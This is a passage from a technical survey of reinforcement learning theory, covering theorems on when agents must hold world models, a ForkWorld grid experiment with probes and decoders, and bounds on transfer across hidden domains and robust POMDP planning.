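1. A bad action at the shared state loses at least $g$, discounted by at most $\gamma^T$, and the agent reaches that state with probability at least $\rho$. An agent whose total loss is $\varepsilon$ can therefore choose badly there with probability at most $\eta = \varepsilon / (\rho\gamma^T g)$.
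2. Below the threshold, $\eta$ is less than one half. In each domain, the agent therefore usually chooses an action that is good there and bad in the other domain.
3. The same goal and the same distribution of memories would produce the same distribution of actions in both domains. The distributions of memories must therefore differ.

In the robot example, suppose the correct shove earns 1, the wrong one earns 0, and the robot always reaches the table after three steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, the threshold is 0.485. If the robot loses at most 0.1 in each domain, $\eta$ is about 0.10. Some set of memory states must then be at least 79 percentage points more likely in one domain than in the other.

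Standard POMDP theory shows that a belief is sufficient for optimal action. This theorem shows that some information about the domain is necessary, whether or not the agent stores it as a belief. The agent need not keep that information once it can tell what to do from its location, as in the signal maze that Suau and colleagues studied.

### Recovering the dynamics from memory

Remembering whether a block is heavy or light is much less than having a model of how blocks move. The second theorem from Yamin and colleagues therefore adds a stronger assumption, which uses auxiliary goals that test one-step predictions. One such goal might give a reward of 1 if the block moves at the next step and 0 otherwise. The value of pushing is then the probability that the push moves the block.

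Suppose that the agent's memory is sufficient to predict the value of every action for every auxiliary goal, with an error of at most $\varepsilon_{val}$. Suppose also that these goals can approximate all the predictions of interest to within $\varepsilon_{span}$. There is then a decoder that recovers the next-state distribution from memory and action, with an error of at most

$$2(\varepsilon_{val} + \varepsilon_{span})$$

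Errors of 0.03 and 0.01, for example, give a limit of 0.08 on the error in any of these predictions.

The conclusion follows largely from the assumption, since a memory that predicts the auxiliary values already predicts the transitions. An agent can succeed at ordinary tasks without such a memory. For example, a robot that remembers only the product of a block's mass and friction can keep the block sliding, but cannot predict what will happen when it lifts the block.

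### The ForkWorld experiment

Yamin and colleagues tested these ideas in a small grid called ForkWorld. A corridor leads to a fork three steps from the start, with one arm going up and the other down. The agent sees its position and which end to reach. In half the episodes, a hidden switch swaps the effects of the "up" and "down" actions. Reaching the correct end gives a reward of 1, and each step subtracts 0.01.

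Each agent trained for 5,000 episodes, and the experimenters repeated the training with eight random seeds. There are four combinations of goal and domain. The game and the trained policies were deterministic in the evaluation, so each trained agent either always or never succeeded in a given combination. The success rates are therefore equivalent to a score out of 32:

| Agent | Receives the domain? | Success rate | Combinations solved, out of 32 |
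|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | No | 0.19 | 6 |
| Window of three steps | No | 0.88 | 28 |
| Recurrent, sees states | No | 0.75 | 24 |
| Recurrent, sees states and actions | No | 0.78 | 25 |
| No memory | Yes | 1.00 | 32 |
| Recurrent, sees states and actions | Yes | 0.78 | 25 |

The memoryless agent did worse than its lack of memory explains. Without memory, a deterministic agent cannot exceed a success rate of 0.50, but this agent could have reached that rate by always pressing "up" when the goal is at the top and "down" when it is at the bottom. Yamin and colleagues found that it often hesitated at the fork or retreated into the corridor instead, and they attribute this to conflicting training signals from the two domains.

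Missing information does not fully explain the recurrent agents' shortfall either. The recurrent agent that received the domain solved 25 combinations, the same number as the comparable agent that did not. Training difficulties are a more likely explanation, since Ni and colleagues had already found that recurrent agents are sensitive to design and tuning. The agents with memory scored 24, 25 and 28, which is too close to rank them with only eight seeds.

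The experimenters also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the domain from an agent's internal state. On the first visit to the fork, its accuracy was 0.48, no better than chance. On later visits, it was 0.50 for the memoryless agent, 0.97 for both the window agent and the recurrent agent that saw only states, and 1.00 for the recurrent agent that also saw actions.

These results fit the idea that the agents learn the domain by trying an arm. However, the probe could also have benefited from the fact that only some episodes include later visits. An efficient agent returns to the fork only after a wrong guess. If it always tries "up" first, it returns only in the swapped domain when the goal is at the top, and only in the normal domain when the goal is at the bottom, so the goal alone would reveal the domain on those visits. Comparing the results with those of a probe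 that receives only the goal would show how much this matters.

Another test used a decoder trained to predict the next position from the agent's internal state and action. The baseline in the table always predicts the most common next position.

| Agent | Decoder error at the fork | Baseline error |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Window of three steps | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Recurrent, sees states | 0.17 | 0.46 |
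| Recurrent, sees states and actions | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| No memory, receives the domain | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Recurrent, receives the domain | 0.00 | 0.52 |

Memory made the transitions more predictable, as the second theorem suggests, but agents with better predictions were not always more successful. Among the agents that did not receive the domain, the window agent solved the most combinations, yet its decoder improved on the baseline less than that of any other agent with memory. The recurrent agent that received the domain failed in seven combinations even though its decoder error was zero.

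### How well ForkWorld fits the theorem

Yamin and colleagues built ForkWorld to satisfy the conditions of the first theorem. Its two domains require opposite actions at the fork, but its costs and discount factor imply that no agent without the domain label can keep its loss below the threshold.

At the fork, a correct first move followed by the best route is worth 0.950. Waiting for one step before moving correctly is worth 0.931, and a first move into the wrong arm is worth 0.912, because the agent has to come back. The gap $g$ is the difference between the best action and the next best, which is 0.0195. Even if $\rho$ is 1, the threshold is only

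$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 1 \times 0.99^3 \times 0.0195 \approx 0.0095$$

The corridor provides no evidence about the switch, so the agent's memory cannot differ between the domains when it first reaches the fork. The agent therefore has to guess which arm to choose. Choosing each arm half of the time loses about 0.0188 in each domain, roughly twice the threshold, and any other way of choosing loses more in at least one domain. If an agent could still keep its loss below the threshold, the theorem would be false.

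Later visits do not meet the conditions either. The theorem requires every near-optimal policy to be likely to reach the shared state at the chosen time, but the best policy for a known domain goes straight to the goal and never returns to the fork. The probe found different memories in a situation the theorem does not cover, so the experiment illustrates how an agent can store information about its domain but does not test the theorem's prediction. A sign in the corridor showing the state of the switch would allow that test.

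An agent can reach the goal in every episode of ForkWorld without knowing the domain. It can try one arm and, if that arm is wrong, turn back and reach the goal in eight steps instead of six. The theorem's standard is strict enough that an agent can always reach the goal and still fail to meet the standard because it takes too many steps.

The difficulty arises whenever an agent must give up reward to get information. In the tiger problem, an agent that knew where the tiger was would earn 10 a round, while the best policy without that knowledge earns about 4. An uninformed agent therefore cannot be near-optimal relative to the informed one, however well it learns. The epistemic POMDP provides a better standard for such cases because it compares policies that all start with the same uncertainty. Yamin and colleagues' theorem does not determine what an agent must remember to do well by that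 standard.

### Objections to inferring a world model

In 1991, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that intelligent agents do not need internal models because they can react to the world itself. Richens and colleagues reply that this can work for goals that end after one step, but not for an agent that succeeds across many long goals. Their reply uses "having a model" in a broad sense: they prove that the agent's policy contains enough information to reconstruct the transition probabilities, but acknowledge that this does not show that the agent uses a model to plan. The theorem would also apply to a huge table with the right action for every goal and history, even though looking up an entry involves no prediction. Zhu notes that "world model" remains loosely defined and that, under some uses of the term, any policy implicitly contains one.

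Showing that a network uses a model requires evidence from inside the network. Richens and Everitt cite an experiment with a language model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. When researchers altered its internal representation of the board, its predictions changed to match the altered position, even for positions outside its training data. Richens and colleagues caution that using this kind of test to prove that models are necessary can be circular, because consistent responses to such interventions already presuppose something like a causal model.

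Another objection is that an observer can attribute beliefs to almost any behaviour. Theorems in decision theory, such as Leonard Savage's, show that an agent with consistent enough preferences acts as if it had probabilities and a utility function. Richens and colleagues note that this description might fit even random actions, which require no knowledge of the environment. Their own theorem avoids this problem because it defines success by performance in the real environment, so the recovered probabilities have to be close to the true ones. If the agent succeeds only according to its own model, the same procedure recovers that model, accurate or not.

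Yamin and colleagues describe the good regulator theorem (Conant and Ashby, 1970) as the classical statement that a good controller must model the system it controls. Richens and Everitt argue that the theorem establishes much less, as do Richens and colleagues. It shows that, under certain conditions, some optimal controller acts as a deterministic function of the system's state. That function could give the same action in every state, so it need not contain information about how the system behaves.

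Inferring an agent's model of its environment from its behaviour can also underestimate what the agent knows, because an agent with accurate knowledge may plan badly and make choices that do not reveal it. Richens and colleagues note that probes of a network's internal state may reveal the knowledge in such cases.

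## Bounds on transfer: what is provably possible and impossible

The theorems about world models assume an agent that already succeeds across a family of environments. Learning theory covers how an agent reaches that point, including how much experience it needs and which families require a prohibitive amount.

### Hidden domains that look alike

Kwon and colleagues prove that in a latent MDP with $M$ hidden domains, the number of episodes needed to learn a good policy can grow exponentially with $M$, even if every transition is deterministic.

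A version of their construction with three domains and ten actions shows why. At each step one action is correct, and the agent doesn't know which. Its action either lets the episode continue or leads to a dead end without reward.

| Step | Domain 1 | Domain 2 | Domain 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Continues if right | Always continues | Continues if wrong |
| 2 | Continues if right | Continues if wrong | Continues if right |
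| 3 | Reward of 1 if right | No reward | No reward |

Whatever the agent does, one domain ends the episode at step 1, another ends it at step 2, and the third lets it continue to step 3. A third of the episodes therefore end at each step, whether the agent's actions were right or wrong. The agent can learn which actions are right only from the reward for three right actions in a row, so it has to search 1,000 sequences. With six domains, it would have to search a million.

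In general, coming within $\varepsilon$ of the best return can take at least on the order of

$$\frac{(SA/M)^M}{\varepsilon^2}$$

episodes, where $S$ is the number of states and $A$ the number of actions. However, only domain 1 pays in the example, so the best policy averages just $1/M$ per episode. Adding domains makes the right sequence harder to find but also less valuable.

Telling the agent its domain after each episode removes the difficulty. If it learns that it was in domain 1 and the episode stopped at step 1, it can infer that its first action was wrong. There are nine wrong actions at each of three steps, so it can fail at most 27 times in domain 1, and it needs about 80 episodes across all domains to rule them out. For the general case, Kwon and colleagues give an algorithm that keeps a separate model of each domain and favours actions it has rarely tried there. Its total regret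 grows with the square root of the number of episodes, so its average regret per episode shrinks towards zero. The guarantee bounds the data required but not the computation needed for planning.

An agent can also label its own episodes by domain if the domains differ enough. If a push moves a heavy block 20% of the time and a light one 80% of the time, 13 pushes identify the block with 99% accuracy. At 45% and 55%, it takes about 540 pushes. Kwon and colleagues' main condition is that every action in every state must distinguish every pair of domains by some minimum amount. This is strict, because two blocks that respond differently to a push look the same while the robot's hand is moving through the air. The agent also needs a roughly correct model to start from, and learning one requires further assumptions.

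The 2021 paper left open whether an agent could learn without such assumptions when $M$ is small. In a 2024 follow-up, *RL in Latent MDPs is Tractable*, Kwon, Mannor and colleagues gave an algorithm that can. The exponential growth with $M$ remains, as the lower bound shows it must.

### When similar domains are still hard

If two domains are similar enough, a policy trained in one must work in the other. Suppose episodes last $H$ steps and returns lie between 0 and 1. If rewards differ by at most $\xi_r$ and transition probabilities by at most $\xi_{tr}$, a classical result called the simulation lemma limits the change in any policy's return to

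$$H(\xi_r + \xi_{tr})$$

With 100 steps and a difference of 0.0005 at each step, the limit is 0.1, so the best policy for one domain loses at most 0.2 in the other.

This guarantee becomes useless once the differences reach about $1/H$. Malik, Li and Ravikumar (2021), in *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?*, prove that finding a policy that works across the family can then take exponentially many queries. This holds even if one policy is optimal from the starting state in every domain, each domain is easy to solve on its own, and the agent can try any action in any state without first having to reach it.

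The construction is a tree of left-or-right choices. With 40 levels, the first half of the tree leads to 524,288 branches. In any one domain, every branch contains a route with a total reward of 1. Only one branch has the same rewarding route in every domain, so a policy that follows that route succeeds in all of them. An agent can quickly find a rewarding route for its current domain, but it has to search the branches to find the one that transfers.

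Malik and colleagues state that this search takes about $2^H$ queries. Their construction supports only about $2^{H/2}$, because an agent that has found the rewarding route in one branch can check the same place in each of the others with one query. This number is still exponential in $H$. They obtain a similar result when transitions vary instead of rewards.

Malik and colleagues prove that learning becomes efficient under a stronger condition, which they call Strong Proximity, if the domains also share deterministic transitions. Strong Proximity requires one policy to be nearly optimal from every state in every domain, not just from the start.

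Their algorithm chooses one action at a time. It samples many domains, estimates the best return still available after each action, and takes the action with the highest average. In the tree, this average does not help because every branch offers a return of 1 in every domain, but the actions that earn it differ between domains. Under Strong Proximity, the same policy achieves nearly the best return in each domain, so a high average means a single policy can earn it. For ten steps, two actions, an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the formula requires about 67,000 sampled domains per step.

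The rewards in this positive result can differ by any amount between environments, so similarity in rewards and transitions is a poor predictor of transfer. Transfer can be easy across widely varying environments if the same behaviour is best in all of them, and the policy that transfers can be hard to find even when the environments are nearly identical.

### What training in advance can buy

If domains require different actions, even perfect knowledge of the family may not be enough. *On the Power of Pre-training for Generalization in RL* (Ye, Chen et al., 2022) gives an example with one-step episodes and $M$ domains, each of which rewards a different action. If all domains are equally likely, the agent picks the right action $1/M$ of the time, whatever it learned in training. With four domains, it earns 0.75 less reward on average than an agent that knows the domain.

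No family with non-negative rewards is worse than this in relative terms. An uninformed agent can follow the best policy for the domain that contributes most to the informed agent's average return. That domain contributes at least $1/M$ of the average, so the uninformed agent obtains at least that fraction of it.

Ye and colleagues conclude that agents need to interact with the test domain to be near-optimal there. In longer episodes, however, that interaction can happen within the scored episode. If the example lasted 20 steps, an agent with memory could try the four actions in turn until one gives a reward, losing an average of only 1.5 rewards out of 20. The result therefore does not rule out zero-shot transfer by a recurrent agent.

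They also studied agents that keep learning in the test domain for $K$ episodes. In one kind of domain family, each action's average reward can take any value between 0 and 1. There, the benefit of training in advance eventually levels off, because the agent keeps collecting data while its prior knowledge stays fixed. As $K$ grows without limit, even an agent that knows the exact distribution of domains has at least one sixteenth of the regret of an algorithm without that knowledge.

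This limit does not apply to every family. If a motor is either normal or reversed, an agent that knows both possibilities can identify its domain from one press and lose nothing after that. Prior knowledge also helps far more over a few episodes, when the agent has little data of its own.

For a fixed $K$, Ye and colleagues propose a method called policy collection-elimination:

1. In training, the agent collects a small set of policies, so that almost every domain has a nearly optimal one in the set. It also records the return that each policy should earn.
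2. In the test, it runs the policy with the highest recorded return.
3. If the average return differs too much from the record, it discards that policy and tries the next.

Let $C$ be the smallest number of domains that together account for a share $1 - 1/\sqrt{K}$ of the probability. Up to constant factors, the regret is at most

$$\sqrt{C K \log^2 K} + C$$

Suppose 20 domains account for 99% of the probability, and the test lasts 10,000 episodes with returns between 0 and 1. The formula gives a bound of about 4,100. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and 20 steps per episode, the usual bound for learning from scratch, $\sqrt{SAHK}$, is about 45,000, which is uninformative because an agent cannot lose more than 10,000 in total. The smaller bound requires on the order of $CK$ = 200,000 sampled training domains.

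The formula counts domains rather than the policies needed to handle them. If a thousand masses are equally likely, $C$ is close to a thousand, even if one careful push works for all of them. The algorithm may need far fewer policies than that, but Ye and colleagues did not prove a bound that reflects this.

### More data or more domains

Huang and colleagues derive a bound for AdaRL that separates the benefit of more data per domain from the benefit of more domains. Let $n$ be the number of training domains and $m$ the number of samples from each. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

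$$\text{test error} \le \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{D_{KL} + \log(2nm/\delta)}{2(m-1)}} + \sqrt{\frac{D_{KL} + \log(2n/\delta)}{2(n-1)}}$$

Each error is the gap between a state's predicted value and its true optimal value, on a scale from 0 to 1. $D_{KL}$ measures how much the learned distribution over the domain's factors differs from the one assumed before training. The first square root shrinks as the agent collects more data from each domain, while the second shrinks only as the agent trains in more domains.

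With $D_{KL} = 5$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the two terms are:

| Training domains | Data term, 100 samples per domain | Data term, 10,000 samples per domain | Domain term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.27 | 0.03 | 1.13 |
| 50 | 0.29 | 0.03 | 0.36 |
| 500 | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| 5,000 | 0.33 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

With five domains, the domain term alone exceeds the largest possible error, so the bound guarantees nothing, however much data the agent collects. AdaRL trained on five gravity values in its cart-pole experiment, so this theorem cannot explain its good results there, though they are still evidence about the method.

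Keeping only the factors that matter tightens the bound, because every independent factor adds to $D_{KL}$. With 50 domains, raising $D_{KL}$ from 5 to 20 would increase the domain term from 0.36 to 0.53.

The bound concerns predicted values, so it does not directly limit the return lost by acting on them. It also assumes that the test domain comes from the same distribution as the training domains, which means it does not cover AdaRL's extrapolation tests, such as testing at a gravity of 55 after training on values up to 40.

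### Learning a shared causal structure

Another kind of guarantee holds even when the task changes completely, as long as the environments largely share their transition dynamics. In *Provably Efficient Causal Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Systematic Generalization* (2022), Mutti, De Santi and colleagues consider a large, possibly infinite, set of environments. Feature vectors describe the states and actions, and the transition function has a part that all environments share and a part specific to each. The agent explores some of the environments without reward and must then be able to plan for any reward function in any environment of the set.

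Mutti and colleagues' algorithm recovers the shared causal structure and then estimates the transition probabilities that go with it. It requires each feature to depend on only a few others. For example, a general transition table for ten yes-or-no features has over a million free probabilities per action, but 80 are enough if each feature depends on only three others.

Under these assumptions, the number of samples needed grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The planning error can be made as small as desired, except for a remainder that comes from the part specific to each environment. If two blocks obey the same laws but differ greatly in mass, this remainder can be large, and the agent would have to learn the mass in some other way. The result also assumes that the agent sees the full state, so it does not cover hidden positions or noisy sensors.

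### Starting farther from the goal

*Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, by Mustakim and Lehnert (2026), gives a bound for POMDPs in which training and test episodes never start in the same states. The transition, emission and reward functions stay fixed, so no causal factor varies.

The agent uses an abstraction, a rule that sorts histories into a limited number of abstract states. It learns a policy for those states in training and reuses it in the test. Compared with the best policy for the test, its loss is at most

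$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{d}\Big[\underbrace{e_r + \tfrac{\gamma}{2} V_{max}\, e_p}_{\text{approximation}} + \underbrace{e'_r + \tfrac{\gamma}{2} V_{max}\, e'_p}_{\text{estimation}}\Big]$$

Here $V_{max}$ is the highest possible return. The approximation errors $e_r$ and $e_p$ are the reward and transition errors caused by treating different histories as the same. The estimation errors $e'_r$ and $e'_p$ measure how much the abstract model changes between training and test. The sum covers the histories that the best policy visits in the test and those that the learned policy visits, so errors on other histories do not affect the bound.

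The bound is loose when the agent looks far ahead. Suppose rewards are at most 1 and the only error is an $e_p$ of 0.01. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the bound is 0.9 out of a maximum return of 10, but at $\gamma = 0.99$ it is 99 out of a maximum of 100.

#### Warm and cold

The paper's main example resembles the children's game of hot and cold. An agent moves up, down, left or right on an infinite grid. It observes only whether its last move brought it closer to the goal ("warm") or not ("cold"), never its position. It trains from starting points within three steps of the goal and is tested from much farther away.

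The agent only needs to know which way to go, and Mustakim and Lehnert reduce this to eight directions. For example, the agent can move up or down while it stays warm, step back once it turns cold, then do the same to the left or right. Two wrong first guesses and one overshoot add at most six steps, so a goal 50 steps away takes at most 56 steps and one 500 steps away takes at most 506.

In the experiment, Mustakim and Lehnert defined an abstract state as the last few actions and observations, rather than using the eight directions themselves, and varied how many steps it included. They listed every recent history that could occur near the goal and counted how often each action was optimal after it. In the test, the agent chose each action with probability proportional to its count, or at random if the history was not on the list.

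At 50 steps from the goal, the agent made the fewest mistakes when it remembered four steps. Remembering only one or two left out too much information. Longer histories almost revealed the agent's position, so when the agent was far from the goal, its history was often missing from the list. With four actions and two observations, four steps allow up to 4,096 combinations and eight steps nearly 17 million, although many of these cannot occur.

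The experiment shows that remembering less can help an agent transfer. But the experimenters chose the abstraction and used the true positions to find the optimal actions, so the experiment does not show that an agent would learn what to forget.

A smaller example shows that training must still cover every instruction the agent will need. A sign at the start tells the agent to go left or right, and the agent sees no further signs. An agent trained on both signs close to the goal can follow them from any distance, but one that has only seen "right" cannot know what "left" means.

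#### How much of the trade-off has a proof

Mustakim and Lehnert also derive a formula for the best number of abstract states. Part of it estimates how often the agent reaches abstract states in testing that it never saw in training. If the agent trains for 100 steps, the expected share of test visits that are to unseen states is 7% with 8 abstract states, 50% with 100 and 91% with 1,000. This assumes that, in training and in testing, the agent visits the abstract states with randomly drawn frequencies.

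The other part is supposed to show that approximation error falls as the number of abstract states $N$ grows. In the formula, this error shrinks as $1/N^A$, where $A$ is the number of actions, but the supporting lemma gives only $N^{-1/A}$ for rewards and $N^{-1/(NA)}$ for transitions. With 16 abstract states and four actions, these three expressions are about 0.00002, 0.5 and 0.96. The last approaches 1 as $N$ grows, so the lemma does not prove that the transition error shrinks. The evidence for an ideal intermediate size comes from the experiment.

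In principle, the main theorem could also cover a change of mass, because including the mass in the state makes a new mass a new starting state. But if the abstraction treats light and heavy blocks as the same, the estimation error can be very large. Training on blocks that move on 80% of pushes and testing on blocks that move on 20% gives an $e'_p$ of 1.2 for every push. For an agent that only pushes, the bound at $\gamma = 0.9$ is then 108, even though the return cannot exceed 10.

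### Guarantees for the worst domain

Robust planning maximises a policy's worst-case return across a set of domains. It needs no probability distribution over the domains, but it does need a model of each.

*Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Probine and colleagues, 2025) treats finite sets of POMDPs that share states, actions and observations but may differ in their transition, emission and reward functions. Bovy and colleagues show that such a set is equivalent to a single POMDP in which an adversary chooses the starting belief from a set. As before, the domain is folded into the hidden state, but here the adversary chooses the prior over domains. Bovy and colleagues also give exact and approximate algorithms for finding robust policies.

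*Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs* (Galesloot, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2025) handles much larger sets, of more than 100,000 POMDPs. Its algorithm alternates between using formal verification to find the POMDP in which the current policy does worst and taking a gradient step to improve the policy there. The resulting policies also did better than the baselines in POMDPs outside the set, although the worst-case guarantee does not extend to these.

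The tiger problem illustrates a drawback that such a guarantee can have. Suppose the hints are right either 85% or 60% of the time, and in both cases the agent waits until one door has the same lead in hints before it opens a door.

| Lead the agent waits for | Average per step, 85% accuracy | Average per step, 60% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Two hints | +1.1 | −5.7 |
| Nine hints | −0.2 | −0.8 |

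The robust choice is to wait for a lead of nine, which avoids heavy losses when the hints are poor but turns a profit into a small loss when they are good. An agent with a longer memory can avoid much of this drawback. Two successive hints in a round agree 74.5% of the time at the higher accuracy and 52% at the lower one, so over many rounds the agent can work out how accurate its hints are and adjust the lead it waits for.

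Minimising worst-case regret, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues proposed for goal misgeneralisation, can lead to a different policy than maximising worst-case return. Return is always low in the domain with poor hints, so that domain determines the policy with the best worst-case return. Regret also takes into account the return lost when hints are good.

### Assumptions and guarantees compared

Only the robust methods in the last row give a guarantee when the emission function varies in a way that affects the best policy.

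| Result | Main assumptions | What may vary | Guarantee or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwon and colleagues, lower bound | The agent never learns which domain it was in | Transitions, rewards, starting state | Episodes needed can grow exponentially with the number of domains |
| Kwon and colleagues, algorithm | The agent learns the domain after each episode, or can infer it reliably | Transitions, rewards, starting state | Regret grows with the square root of the number of episodes |
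| Malik and colleagues, lower bound | One policy is optimal from the start in every domain | Transitions or rewards, by about $1/H$ | Queries needed can grow exponentially with episode length |
| Malik and colleagues, algorithm | One policy is nearly optimal from every state; transitions are deterministic | Rewards | Polynomial number of queries |
| Ye and colleagues, no interaction | One-step episodes; each domain rewards a different action | Rewards | Average loss of $(M-1)/M$ when domains are equally likely |
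| Ye and colleagues, with interaction | Training and test domains come from one distribution | Transitions, rewards | Regret of about $\sqrt{CK}$, apart from logarithms |
| Huang and colleagues | Training and test domains come from one distribution | Factors that affect transitions or rewards | Limit on the error in predicted values |
| Mutti and colleagues | Shared, sparse causal structure; visible states | Rewards and part of the transitions | Polynomial number of samples, with an error that more data cannot remove |
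| Mustakim and Lehnert | A fixed abstraction of histories | Starting state only | Loss limited by approximation and estimation errors |
| Bovy and colleagues; Galesloot and colleagues | A known model of every POMDP in the set | Transitions, emissions, rewards | A minimum return in every POMDP in the set |
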